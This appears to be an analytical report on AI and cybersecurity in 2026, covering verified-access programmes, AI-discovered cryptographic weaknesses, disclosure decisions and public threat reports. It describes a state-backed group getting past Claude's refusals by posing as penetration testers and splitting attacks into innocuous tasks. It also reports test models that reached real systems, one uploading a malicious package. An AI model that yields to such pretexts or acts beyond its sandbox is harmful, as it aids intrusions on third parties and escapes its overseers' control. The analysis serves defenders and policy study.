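That review depends on keeping records of what members do, which creates its own risk. A bank's records might describe flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet, so it has to trust Anthropic to protect those records. Anthropic allows exceptions for some customers and is developing a way for others to keep the records on computers they control.

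### How the programmes compare

| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Anthropic chose organisations | People and organisations apply | People and organisations apply |
| What it unlocks | Mythos Preview, for security work | Fewer refusals, and Cyber models for some organisations | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Monitoring | Filters flag misuse without blocking it | Monitoring, with some requests still blocked | Filters, stored records and human review |
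| Duty to report findings | Share lessons where able | None for flaws; organisations must report misused logins | None in the public guide |
| Removal | Anthropic controls access | At OpenAI's discretion, or if login security lapses | At Anthropic's discretion, for breaking its policies |

The weakest part of all three programmes is probably the duty to report findings. OpenAI's terms for organisations require customers to report suspected misuse of their logins immediately, but don't require them to tell a software maker about a flaw they find in its product. A verified researcher could use the model to find the missing length check in the compression library and tell nobody. Selling the flaw to criminals would break the rule that members may use the model only for defence, but OpenAI could enforce that rule only if it found out about the sale.

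OpenAI's terms also make a company pay, without limit, for harm to others if someone uses its login in breach of the rules. This gives an established bank a strong reason to guard its logins, but it would hardly deter a fake company with no money.

### The risk of admitting an attacker

Admitting more members helps more defenders, but makes it more likely that an attacker controls at least one account. Suppose that attackers own or have taken over one account in a thousand. The chance that they control at least one is about 5% among 50 accounts and more than 99% among 5,000, where they would control five on average. Admitting only 50 organisations is riskier than the 5% figure suggests, because each may give many employees access to the model.

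The best-known defenders are also attractive targets. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper advocating differential access, proposes giving makers of operating systems and similar companies nearly unrestricted models. It argues that their strong security makes stolen logins less likely, but acknowledges that hostile states have more reason to target them. Small teams are less attractive to hostile states but may be easier to break into.

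OpenAI and Anthropic both limit this risk by giving most members fewer capabilities than the top tiers. This is sensible because the harm from a bad account depends on what it can do before someone notices. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Rejecting an attacker also achieves less when an open-weight model would do the same job, so strict vetting is most useful for abilities that only the leading models have.

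The companies have commercial reasons to admit more customers and refuse fewer requests. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic's updated September models would interrupt some users' security work roughly 60% less often. More accurate filters could reduce interruptions without adding risk, and would spare many defenders the trouble of applying for access, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a filter has become more accurate or more lenient.

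### The published evidence

Most of the published evidence of benefit comes from OpenAI and its business partners. OpenAI reported using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in an operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, and two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. These results show what OpenAI's own researchers can do with the model, but not what thousands of verified members have achieved with it.

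The closest thing to evidence from members is their endorsements. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm in OpenAI's partner programme, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't completed after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI also credited Codex Security, its tool for searching and repairing code, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws by April. The tool is a separate product, so those fixes don't measure the effect of verifying users.

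There is even less evidence about misuse. OpenAI's announcements from February to August don't give the number of applicants it rejected, members it removed for misuse or flaws that members fixed. Anthropic's guide to its programme doesn't give these figures either. When OpenAI referred to "thousands" of individuals in April, it was describing a planned expansion, not its current membership.

In one known failure, OpenAI's own verification process had a technical error. The company corrected it and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. The error may have let in people whom OpenAI should have rejected, or it may only have left honest members with incomplete checks. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected, how long they had access or whether anyone misused it.

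## The encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

In December, Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Less than five months earlier, the company had published two new attacks of its own, along with some of the instructions it gave the model. Between the publication and the ban, AI models found more weaknesses in encryption, and the models' developers published some and withheld others.

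### Attacks on HAWK and a weakened AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2026 it was in the third round of a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, and nobody was relying on it yet. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work.

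HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's grid. Of the two copies of the model that investigated, the first dropped the idea too early and the second worked out how to use it. They exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack worked.

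The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, which the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected work falls from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. An ordinary attacker could do that in hours. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Attacking HAWK-512 takes an estimated 2¹⁰⁸ operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰ (The Hacker News, 2026). Doubling the key length would have restored the lost security but removed the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The scheme soon left the competition, as zkSecurity noted.

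The second attack was on AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. At one stage, earlier attacks had to try 256 possible values and look each one up in a huge table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough, though each fingerprint takes longer to compute.

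Nobody could carry out the AES attack, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages with the same key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, called the AES result a small increment and the HAWK result very meaningful. The HAWK attack concerned him because the model needed no fundamentally new mathematics to find it, only a more thorough application of well-known tools than anyone had managed before. He expected AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography, which includes signatures and key agreement, than against ciphers like AES. Public-key methods depend on a handful of neatly structured mathematical problems, and too few people have studied those problems to be sure that no good attacks remain.

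Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both papers, code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It also helped academics at three universities build CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests of how well AI models break ciphers. Anthropic held back details of some newer results, including a practical attack on a shortened version of a cipher for small devices, because it was still checking them. Two researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, although the model had found it in a week.

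Rivals would have learned little from the published instructions. The model had at first responded that there was nothing easy to find in AES, and the researcher mainly told it to keep trying and aim higher. The news that this worked was probably more useful to them. In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, a decision two companies had to make within months. Anthropic said that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question.

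### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent results about lattices to several cryptographers on the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. Two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs documents, depend on lattices with extra structure. Two weeks later, Anthropic published its papers and CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

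The main result was an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, a term for how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. A simple quasi-polynomial attack might take n^(log₂ n) steps, and the same increase would raise that number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers had believed that the work needed to attack structured lattices grew much faster than this.

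The slower growth matters little at the sizes people use. The exponent in Anthropic's attack is far larger than in the simple example, and CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The panel called the scale of the attack "galactic". Older attacks need much less computation and are already impractical. The new attack does best as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by combining more blocks of that size.

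Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. It also found no better quantum attack on lattices without extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind those lattices. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence in their favour. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the new algorithms did not break lattice-based cryptography.

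CIRG advised people to keep switching to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. It thought delay would be worse, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources. But it expected someone to improve the attack soon and could not tell whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. It therefore wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives based on different mathematics. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen.

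The panel also asked AI companies to report what attacks their models had tried, which systems had withstood them, and how much effort went into each attempt. These reports would make the record of failed attacks much more complete. Attackers could also use the reports to avoid wasting time on systems that had withstood attack, but that seems a minor drawback.

### Rumour and Knodel's reading

The public heard that something had happened before they could read any of this. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough. A cryptic social media post pointed people to CIRG's new website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, described days of talk about a "bombshell".

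Mallory Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argued that the precautions had worked, since experts had seen the results early, found no practical break and given calm advice. Cryptographers already plan for algorithms to fail by designing systems that can swap one for another. She faulted the commentary because people had taken the existence of a coordinating group as a sign of catastrophe, and thought such episodes could threaten trust in secure communications more than the weaknesses themselves do. She wanted journalists and policymakers to rely on independent cryptographers and standards bodies, and wrote that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate."

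Her account of the lattice papers is convincing, and it suggests that CIRG could easily have reduced speculation by putting its website online with its first statement. But she published on 3 December, a day after US agencies announced other discoveries that did affect cryptography in use. She cited their announcement only as support for switching to post-quantum standards, and concluded that there was plenty of time.

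Some of the November rumours may have been about those other discoveries. If so, people who waited for the lattice papers would have felt safer than they should have, because the papers did not include the more serious findings. Still, nobody could do anything useful in response to the rumours. A short official warning in November, without technical details, might have served people better than silence or speculation.

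### What the agencies and companies disclosed

On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies warned about the discoveries in a joint statement, but said they did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer whom Paoletto interviewed for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, called such a warning "quite rare".

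The NSA told those operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) notes that the agency did not call these methods broken and had never approved them for such networks. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Some of the urgency came from earlier deadlines. An executive order in June had already given agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems and until 2031 to protect signatures. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) notes that a deadline in the NSA's own rules fell on 1 January.

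NIST followed on 3 December with a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the statement left out the most important facts. It named no algorithms, and its reassurance seemed to concern only the lattice papers, which were already public. Soghoian found it odd that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had given more useful technical information than NIST, the body responsible for civilian standards.

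Anthropic (2026) published the fullest account, a joint statement with OpenAI, on 5 December. Each company had been testing unreleased models when it discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are mathematical weaknesses, not coding mistakes, so they have been there since the methods were designed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

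They did not name the algorithms or estimate how much computing power an attack would need, and they said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. The dates would help a rival judge how far behind it was, and would also let the public work out how long the companies and the government had waited before warning anyone.

The companies' plans for their own encryption may be the most informative part. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish replacing it in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Replacing encryption in a hurry is expensive, so the new date is better evidence of what they believe than a reassuring statement. It suggests that companies that know the details think several years would be too long and a few months acceptable. They may also have been responding to pressure from the NSA or to the general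 pace of AI progress.

### Guesses and falling prices

Outsiders soon tried to work out which algorithms were weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several early reactions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, compared the methods the NSA wanted removed with those it would tolerate for now. He concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack needs no quantum computer, because otherwise the NSA would have had to mention great progress in building one.

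Other clues suggested roughly the same thing. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one of these curves, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken if any attack beats its intended security level, even one that nobody could carry out in practice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice and called the switch a strategic priority, not an emergency.

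So the secrecy did little to hide where to look. The NSA's list created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, even though the agency kept the working attack to itself. Defenders had conflicting advice. If Valsorda is right, a bank that can't yet adopt the new standards could move its most exposed connections from elliptic curves to large RSA keys, but this would be wasted effort if Prince's assumption is right.

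The warning also contributed to a fall in the price of bitcoin, whose holders prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures. Bitcoin fell by about 21% in six days, from $60,587 on 1 December to $47,633 on 7 December, according to the tickers on Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) and *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Cryptography* (2026). Other news probably contributed, but Reuters attributed a dramatic decline to the announcement. On 3 December, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year moved their coins to newer and more secure address formats.

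Soghoian worried more about a panicked upgrade, which he compared to repairing the year 2000 bug without the years of planning and testing. He thought rushed changes could take down important systems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Companies can't easily stay calm and move quickly without knowing which systems to fix first.

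Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses, though he offered no evidence that it had. Only people with access to classified information can answer. If the agency had found the weaknesses years ago and kept them secret to read other countries' messages, a timely warning could have made the switch slower, cheaper and safer.

### The reported pause and the rules under discussion

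Public information about the government's role comes partly from named officials and executives and partly from anonymous sources.

On the record, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not mention a pause in research, but they cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it. Altman's support for letting the government decide who sees such findings also implies that officials were already making those decisions.

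The details come from unnamed sources. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two people who said that Google had also paused and that its work had nearly stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. If that is correct, the pause did not cover the lattice papers, which Anthropic sent to reviewers in mid-November.

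The same two sources said the NSA was considering rules on security clearances, a first look at findings and limits on commercial users. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for secret contract work, but rarely for theoretical science. Reuters judged that such a requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

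On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed claims that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI even if it had asked companies to pause one narrow kind of work. It might also see the arrangement as something the companies agreed to, not something it requested. Without the text of a request, outsiders can't tell whether the sources' account or the agency's is more accurate.

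If the sources are right, the pause has real drawbacks. One said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) found that industry figures and independent experts sided with Goldwasser, Castro and Grubbs.

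Comparing the two-month delay with a 90-day lead may exaggerate the harm of a pause, because the lead is in general ability, and a company that stops looking for new attacks on encryption can still improve its models. The company would, however, know less about what those models can do to encryption, and defenders need that knowledge to replace weak algorithms before a rival finds the same attacks.

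### Anthropic's ban

Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop new ways to break encryption took effect on 8 December and is close to the reported rule on commercial users. *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the ban also covers attempts to solve the mathematical problems that keep widely used cryptography safe. Automatic checks enforce it on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the ban by saying that AI was rapidly improving at mathematics and cryptography and that "our safeguards need to keep pace", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*.

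Customers can still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code, which preserves most everyday security work, including the search for flaws like the one in wolfSSL. The side effects Anthropic admits to, on number theory and the design of new encryption, are harder to avoid. People who design a cipher have to try to break it, and their requests look much like requests to break a bank's cipher, so a filter can't easily separate the two.

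The ban covers both today's standards and the algorithms that will replace them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A new attack on today's standards mostly helps attackers, since people already know they have to switch. Finding weaknesses in the replacements helps defenders more, because billions of devices are about to adopt them and a weakness found in 2027 will be much easier to deal with than one found in 2032. CIRG asked for more testing of ML-KEM and ML-DSA eight days before the ban. An academic who wants to use Claude for that testing now has to find another model or persuade Anthropic to run the test.

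Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to the models their own staff use, to prevent those models from helping develop new attacks. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because early discovery gives defenders time. They have not explained how much of that testing can continue under the safeguards.

### Whether the findings deserved different treatment

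The findings differed most in whether anyone could use them against systems that people rely on:

| Finding | Systems in use | Feasible attack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | None | Only on the smallest test version | Paper and code |
| Seven-round AES | Only AES with at least ten rounds | No | Paper and the model's reasoning |
| Structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | No, by an enormous margin | Papers |
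| December weaknesses | Yes | Unknown to the public | Their existence and general advice |

Publishing the first three results helped defenders considerably without giving attackers anything they could use. NIST avoided standardising a weak signature scheme, and people adopting the lattice standards learned to keep alternatives ready. These results therefore belong on the open-source side of Swire's model.

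Whether the December findings belong on the military side depends on how much computation the attack needs. If a government could already carry it out, the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat would hold only while nobody else knew the method, and publishing it would be reckless. If the attack is faster than anyone expected but still too slow for anyone to use, the findings would resemble the lattice results, though perhaps with a much smaller margin. CIRG could accept that others would improve the lattice attack because it would have to become vastly faster to matter. That reasoning would not apply to an attack only a thousand times too slow, since the AES result shows that a model can find a speed-up of that order in a week.

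Withholding the method is therefore reasonable in both cases. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. Attackers would learn from official confirmation that their search was worth the money, but they already had a strong hint from informed guesses by 3 December. Defenders have thousands of systems to replace and would gain a lot from knowing which to replace first. The companies could also have given a rough estimate of the resources the attack requires, as CIRG did for the lattice result, without explaining how it works.

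In November, after two weeks of private review, CIRG told the public how serious the lattice attack was. In December, British officials confirmed that the new discovery existed, but no comparable outside panel published an assessment of how practical it was. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. A panel of independent cryptographers could have kept the method secret and still reported whether an attack would cost a million dollars or a sum larger than the world's economy.

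The difference between the findings is a weaker reason to restrict research, because nobody knows in advance whether a model will find a harmless weakness or a dangerous one. A first-look rule would have changed little about the July and November results, since Anthropic gave the government early copies of both. A clearance rule could have prevented many of the cryptographers who judged the lattice attack from seeing it.

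## What public reports of AI-enabled attacks give defenders

Some people who would keep a new attack on encryption secret still want companies to publish threat reports, which describe how attackers have operated and how they used AI. Such a report strengthens defence only if it leads readers to do something useful they wouldn't have done otherwise, such as searching their networks for the same intruders or paying for faster updates.

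### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published the report on 13 November, about two months after noticing the group.

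Claude's training should have made it refuse this work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defences. They also built software that split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked.

An operator chose a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, then stopped for a human to approve the attack. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes choosing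 what to keep.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the number and pace of its requests, which at times reached several per second. That figure leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude. People had to do that work, and Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that it was the hardest part of the operation. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

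Klein thought the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. His estimate is probably more useful to a hospital than the percentage, because if one operator can do the work of several, attackers can target organisations that were previously not worth the effort.

### The missing indicators

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files. A hospital that read the report could not have used it to search its network for GTG-1002. Anthropic gave defenders general advice to try using AI to detect threats, look for flaws and respond to incidents, and to learn what works.

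Security specialists complained at once. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools, and that "there's nothing in the report" for defenders to act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the attackers and that no government had publicly confirmed the identification. Klein later gave some reasons for it, including overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and logs showing that the group mostly worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

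In reply to the main complaint, Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. There is a good reason to keep such a list private: once the addresses are public, attackers know which machines to abandon, whereas defenders may go on catching them with a private list. But organisations outside this group, probably including most hospitals, got no benefit unless their security suppliers were in it.

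Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but also wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, where the model had failed and how often people had to step in. She asked for samples of the prompts and code as well. Private indicators don't provide this information. The prompts are also dual-use, since wording that fooled Claude could help a copycat as well as someone designing a filter.

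A more recent alert shows the limits of public indicators. On 5 December 2026 the FBI published 102 internet addresses that attackers had used in AI-enabled break-ins. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US administration's term for AI, warns readers to check an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent service may now have it. The FBI also suggested looking for "artex", the name of an attack tool, in the labels that programs send when they connect to a website, although an attacker can change that label in seconds.

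The FBI's description of behaviour should stay useful for longer. AI agents send requests in rapid bursts, correct a failed request almost immediately and try any password they find. A water company could plant a fake password in a file and set an alarm to go off when anyone uses it. Someone could have worked out this trap from Anthropic's report, which describes Claude testing stolen passwords on one system after another. Most readers therefore lost less from the lack of indicators than the critics implied. The lack mattered more to any organisation that GTG-1002 had entered without Anthropic's knowledge.

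Threat research that Google published around the same time was less alarming. According to ICAEW's *November cyber roundup*, a newsletter from an accountants' institute, Google found that existing AI tools were not very successful and were still being tested. Google's researchers had examined malicious programs that query a language model while they run, including one that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. Defenders could look for such programs, because most software does not need to contact an AI service. Both companies' findings could be right, because Anthropic had instead watched people direct an attack through its own product.

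Reports by AI companies also leave out attackers who use someone else's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude, where Anthropic was likely to notice them, and suspected that they wanted publicity. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no logs with the developer. Anthropic published a further report in September 2026 covering dozens of groups, but even a complete account of misuse on Claude would give defenders little information about attackers who avoid it.

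### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to report attacks that their own models had carried out without orders from any outsider. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

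Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September assessment, it said testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

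When a model under test breaks into a company's systems, the company can often see that the intruder used a leaked password. Only the testers have records showing that the intruder was their model, what they had told it, and which warning signs it had ignored. These records are most useful to other AI developers, who can check their own test networks for the same error, and to anyone deciding how far to trust a model that believes it is in a simulation. The companies whose systems the models entered mostly learned a familiar lesson about exposed passwords.

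AI developers have taken weeks to publish reports on these attacks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. That report came about four to eight weeks after the break-in, depending on the day in July. Anthropic had taken about as long to publish its report on GTG-1002. A few weeks is reasonable for an investigation, but another developer could run many tests with the same setup error in that time. A one-paragraph notice telling developers to check that their test networks are really disconnected could go out in days and would give attackers almost no useful information.

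### What the public warnings recommended

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, had issued a joint warning before most of these incidents. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, six agency heads told business leaders that AI would transform attack and defence within months. They recommended measures that they acknowledged were not new: connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing updates faster, replacing equipment that its makers no longer support, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing the response to a break-in.

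On 27 August more than 100 companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Crellin's (2026) *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* linked the letter to concern about the models that had escaped their tests. The signatories asked every organisation to treat its defences as urgently as an ongoing incident. They wanted security firms to share what they learn about attackers, governments to pay for the defence of essential services, and AI companies to provide models, money and training. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Several signatories also sell the AI tools that the letter recommends.

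Later warnings described attackers' methods in more detail. On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reported that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs written for authorised testing that direct AI models through an attack. Attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC thought that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that the frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later ones might not be.

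Artex received more attention than any other framework. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, described thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Artex has no model of its own, and most of the attackers' copies that researchers analysed used Chinese models, chosen partly because they were cheap and didn't refuse work described as penetration testing. Some intruders went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours.

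The speed of attacks, for example, should change what defenders do. A hospital whose staff check overnight alerts at nine in the morning may respond six hours too late. For this reason, the FBI recommended in December that computers automatically cut off stolen logins and isolate affected machines, and that staff review the decision afterwards. The hospital would have to accept some false alarms, including ones that lock out a doctor, so it needs to know how fast attacks are to decide whether automatic responses are worthwhile.

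| Warning in 2026 | Main recommendations | Evidence about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, 22 June | Fewer exposed systems, faster updates | A forecast, without figures |
| Open letter, 27 August | More money, tools and help for essential services | A forecast, without figures |
| FBI, 13 November and 5 December | Automatic containment, short-lived logins | Victims, timings, methods and internet addresses |
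| NCSC, 24 November | Established good practice | A "marked rise" since September |

### Japan's figures and the effect of warnings

Businesses in Japan must report serious leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) summarised the commission's counts. The commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. Reports averaged about 190 a month from April to August, then rose to 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

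The commission counted 260 million people affected across the incidents, about twice Japan's population, because it counted the same person again for each leak. The totals also leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

These figures show a rise in reported break-ins, but not how much of it AI caused. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's totals combine attacks made with and without AI. A company may also discover and report a break-in well after it happens, and news of other leaks may prompt companies to check their own systems. Still, it would be surprising if better reporting alone had raised the daily rate fivefold within a month. The Japanese government responded on 30 October by promising emergency measures.

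On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes statement, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, at the launch of the NCSC's annual report, experts Martin described had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws that companies were finding. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise. Delays in reporting may partly explain why the earlier reports differ from the NCSC's announcement. Another likely explanation is that the autumn's attackers mostly didn't need the newly found flaws. The NCSC's examples of what an AI agent can find in minutes included forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, which software patches don't fix.

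AI models were finding far more flaws during the months of record patching, so software makers would have had more to patch even without the Five Eyes statement. The record patching therefore doesn't show that the statement worked. None of the warnings included data on whether organisations had followed earlier advice or suffered fewer break-ins as a result.

An agency could measure whether a detailed alert leads hospitals to close the weakness it describes. It could send the alert to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals on a list a few weeks before the rest, then compare how many in each half had closed the weakness. The agency could do this with routine advice, but delaying an urgent alert would be hard to justify. The signatories of the August letter suggested judging progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but they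 didn't say who would collect the figures.

Publicity had a visible effect on 8 October, when the developer of Artex responded to reports of criminal use by removing the program from GitHub, the site where programmers had been downloading it. By then other people had copies, and a paid version was also available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. The reports may have put off some users and attracted others, but the number of control panels can't show which effect was larger.

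### Sharing in private

A public alert has to leave out anything that would help the attackers who read it. Companies therefore exchange more sensitive details privately, as Anthropic did with its indicators for GTG-1002.

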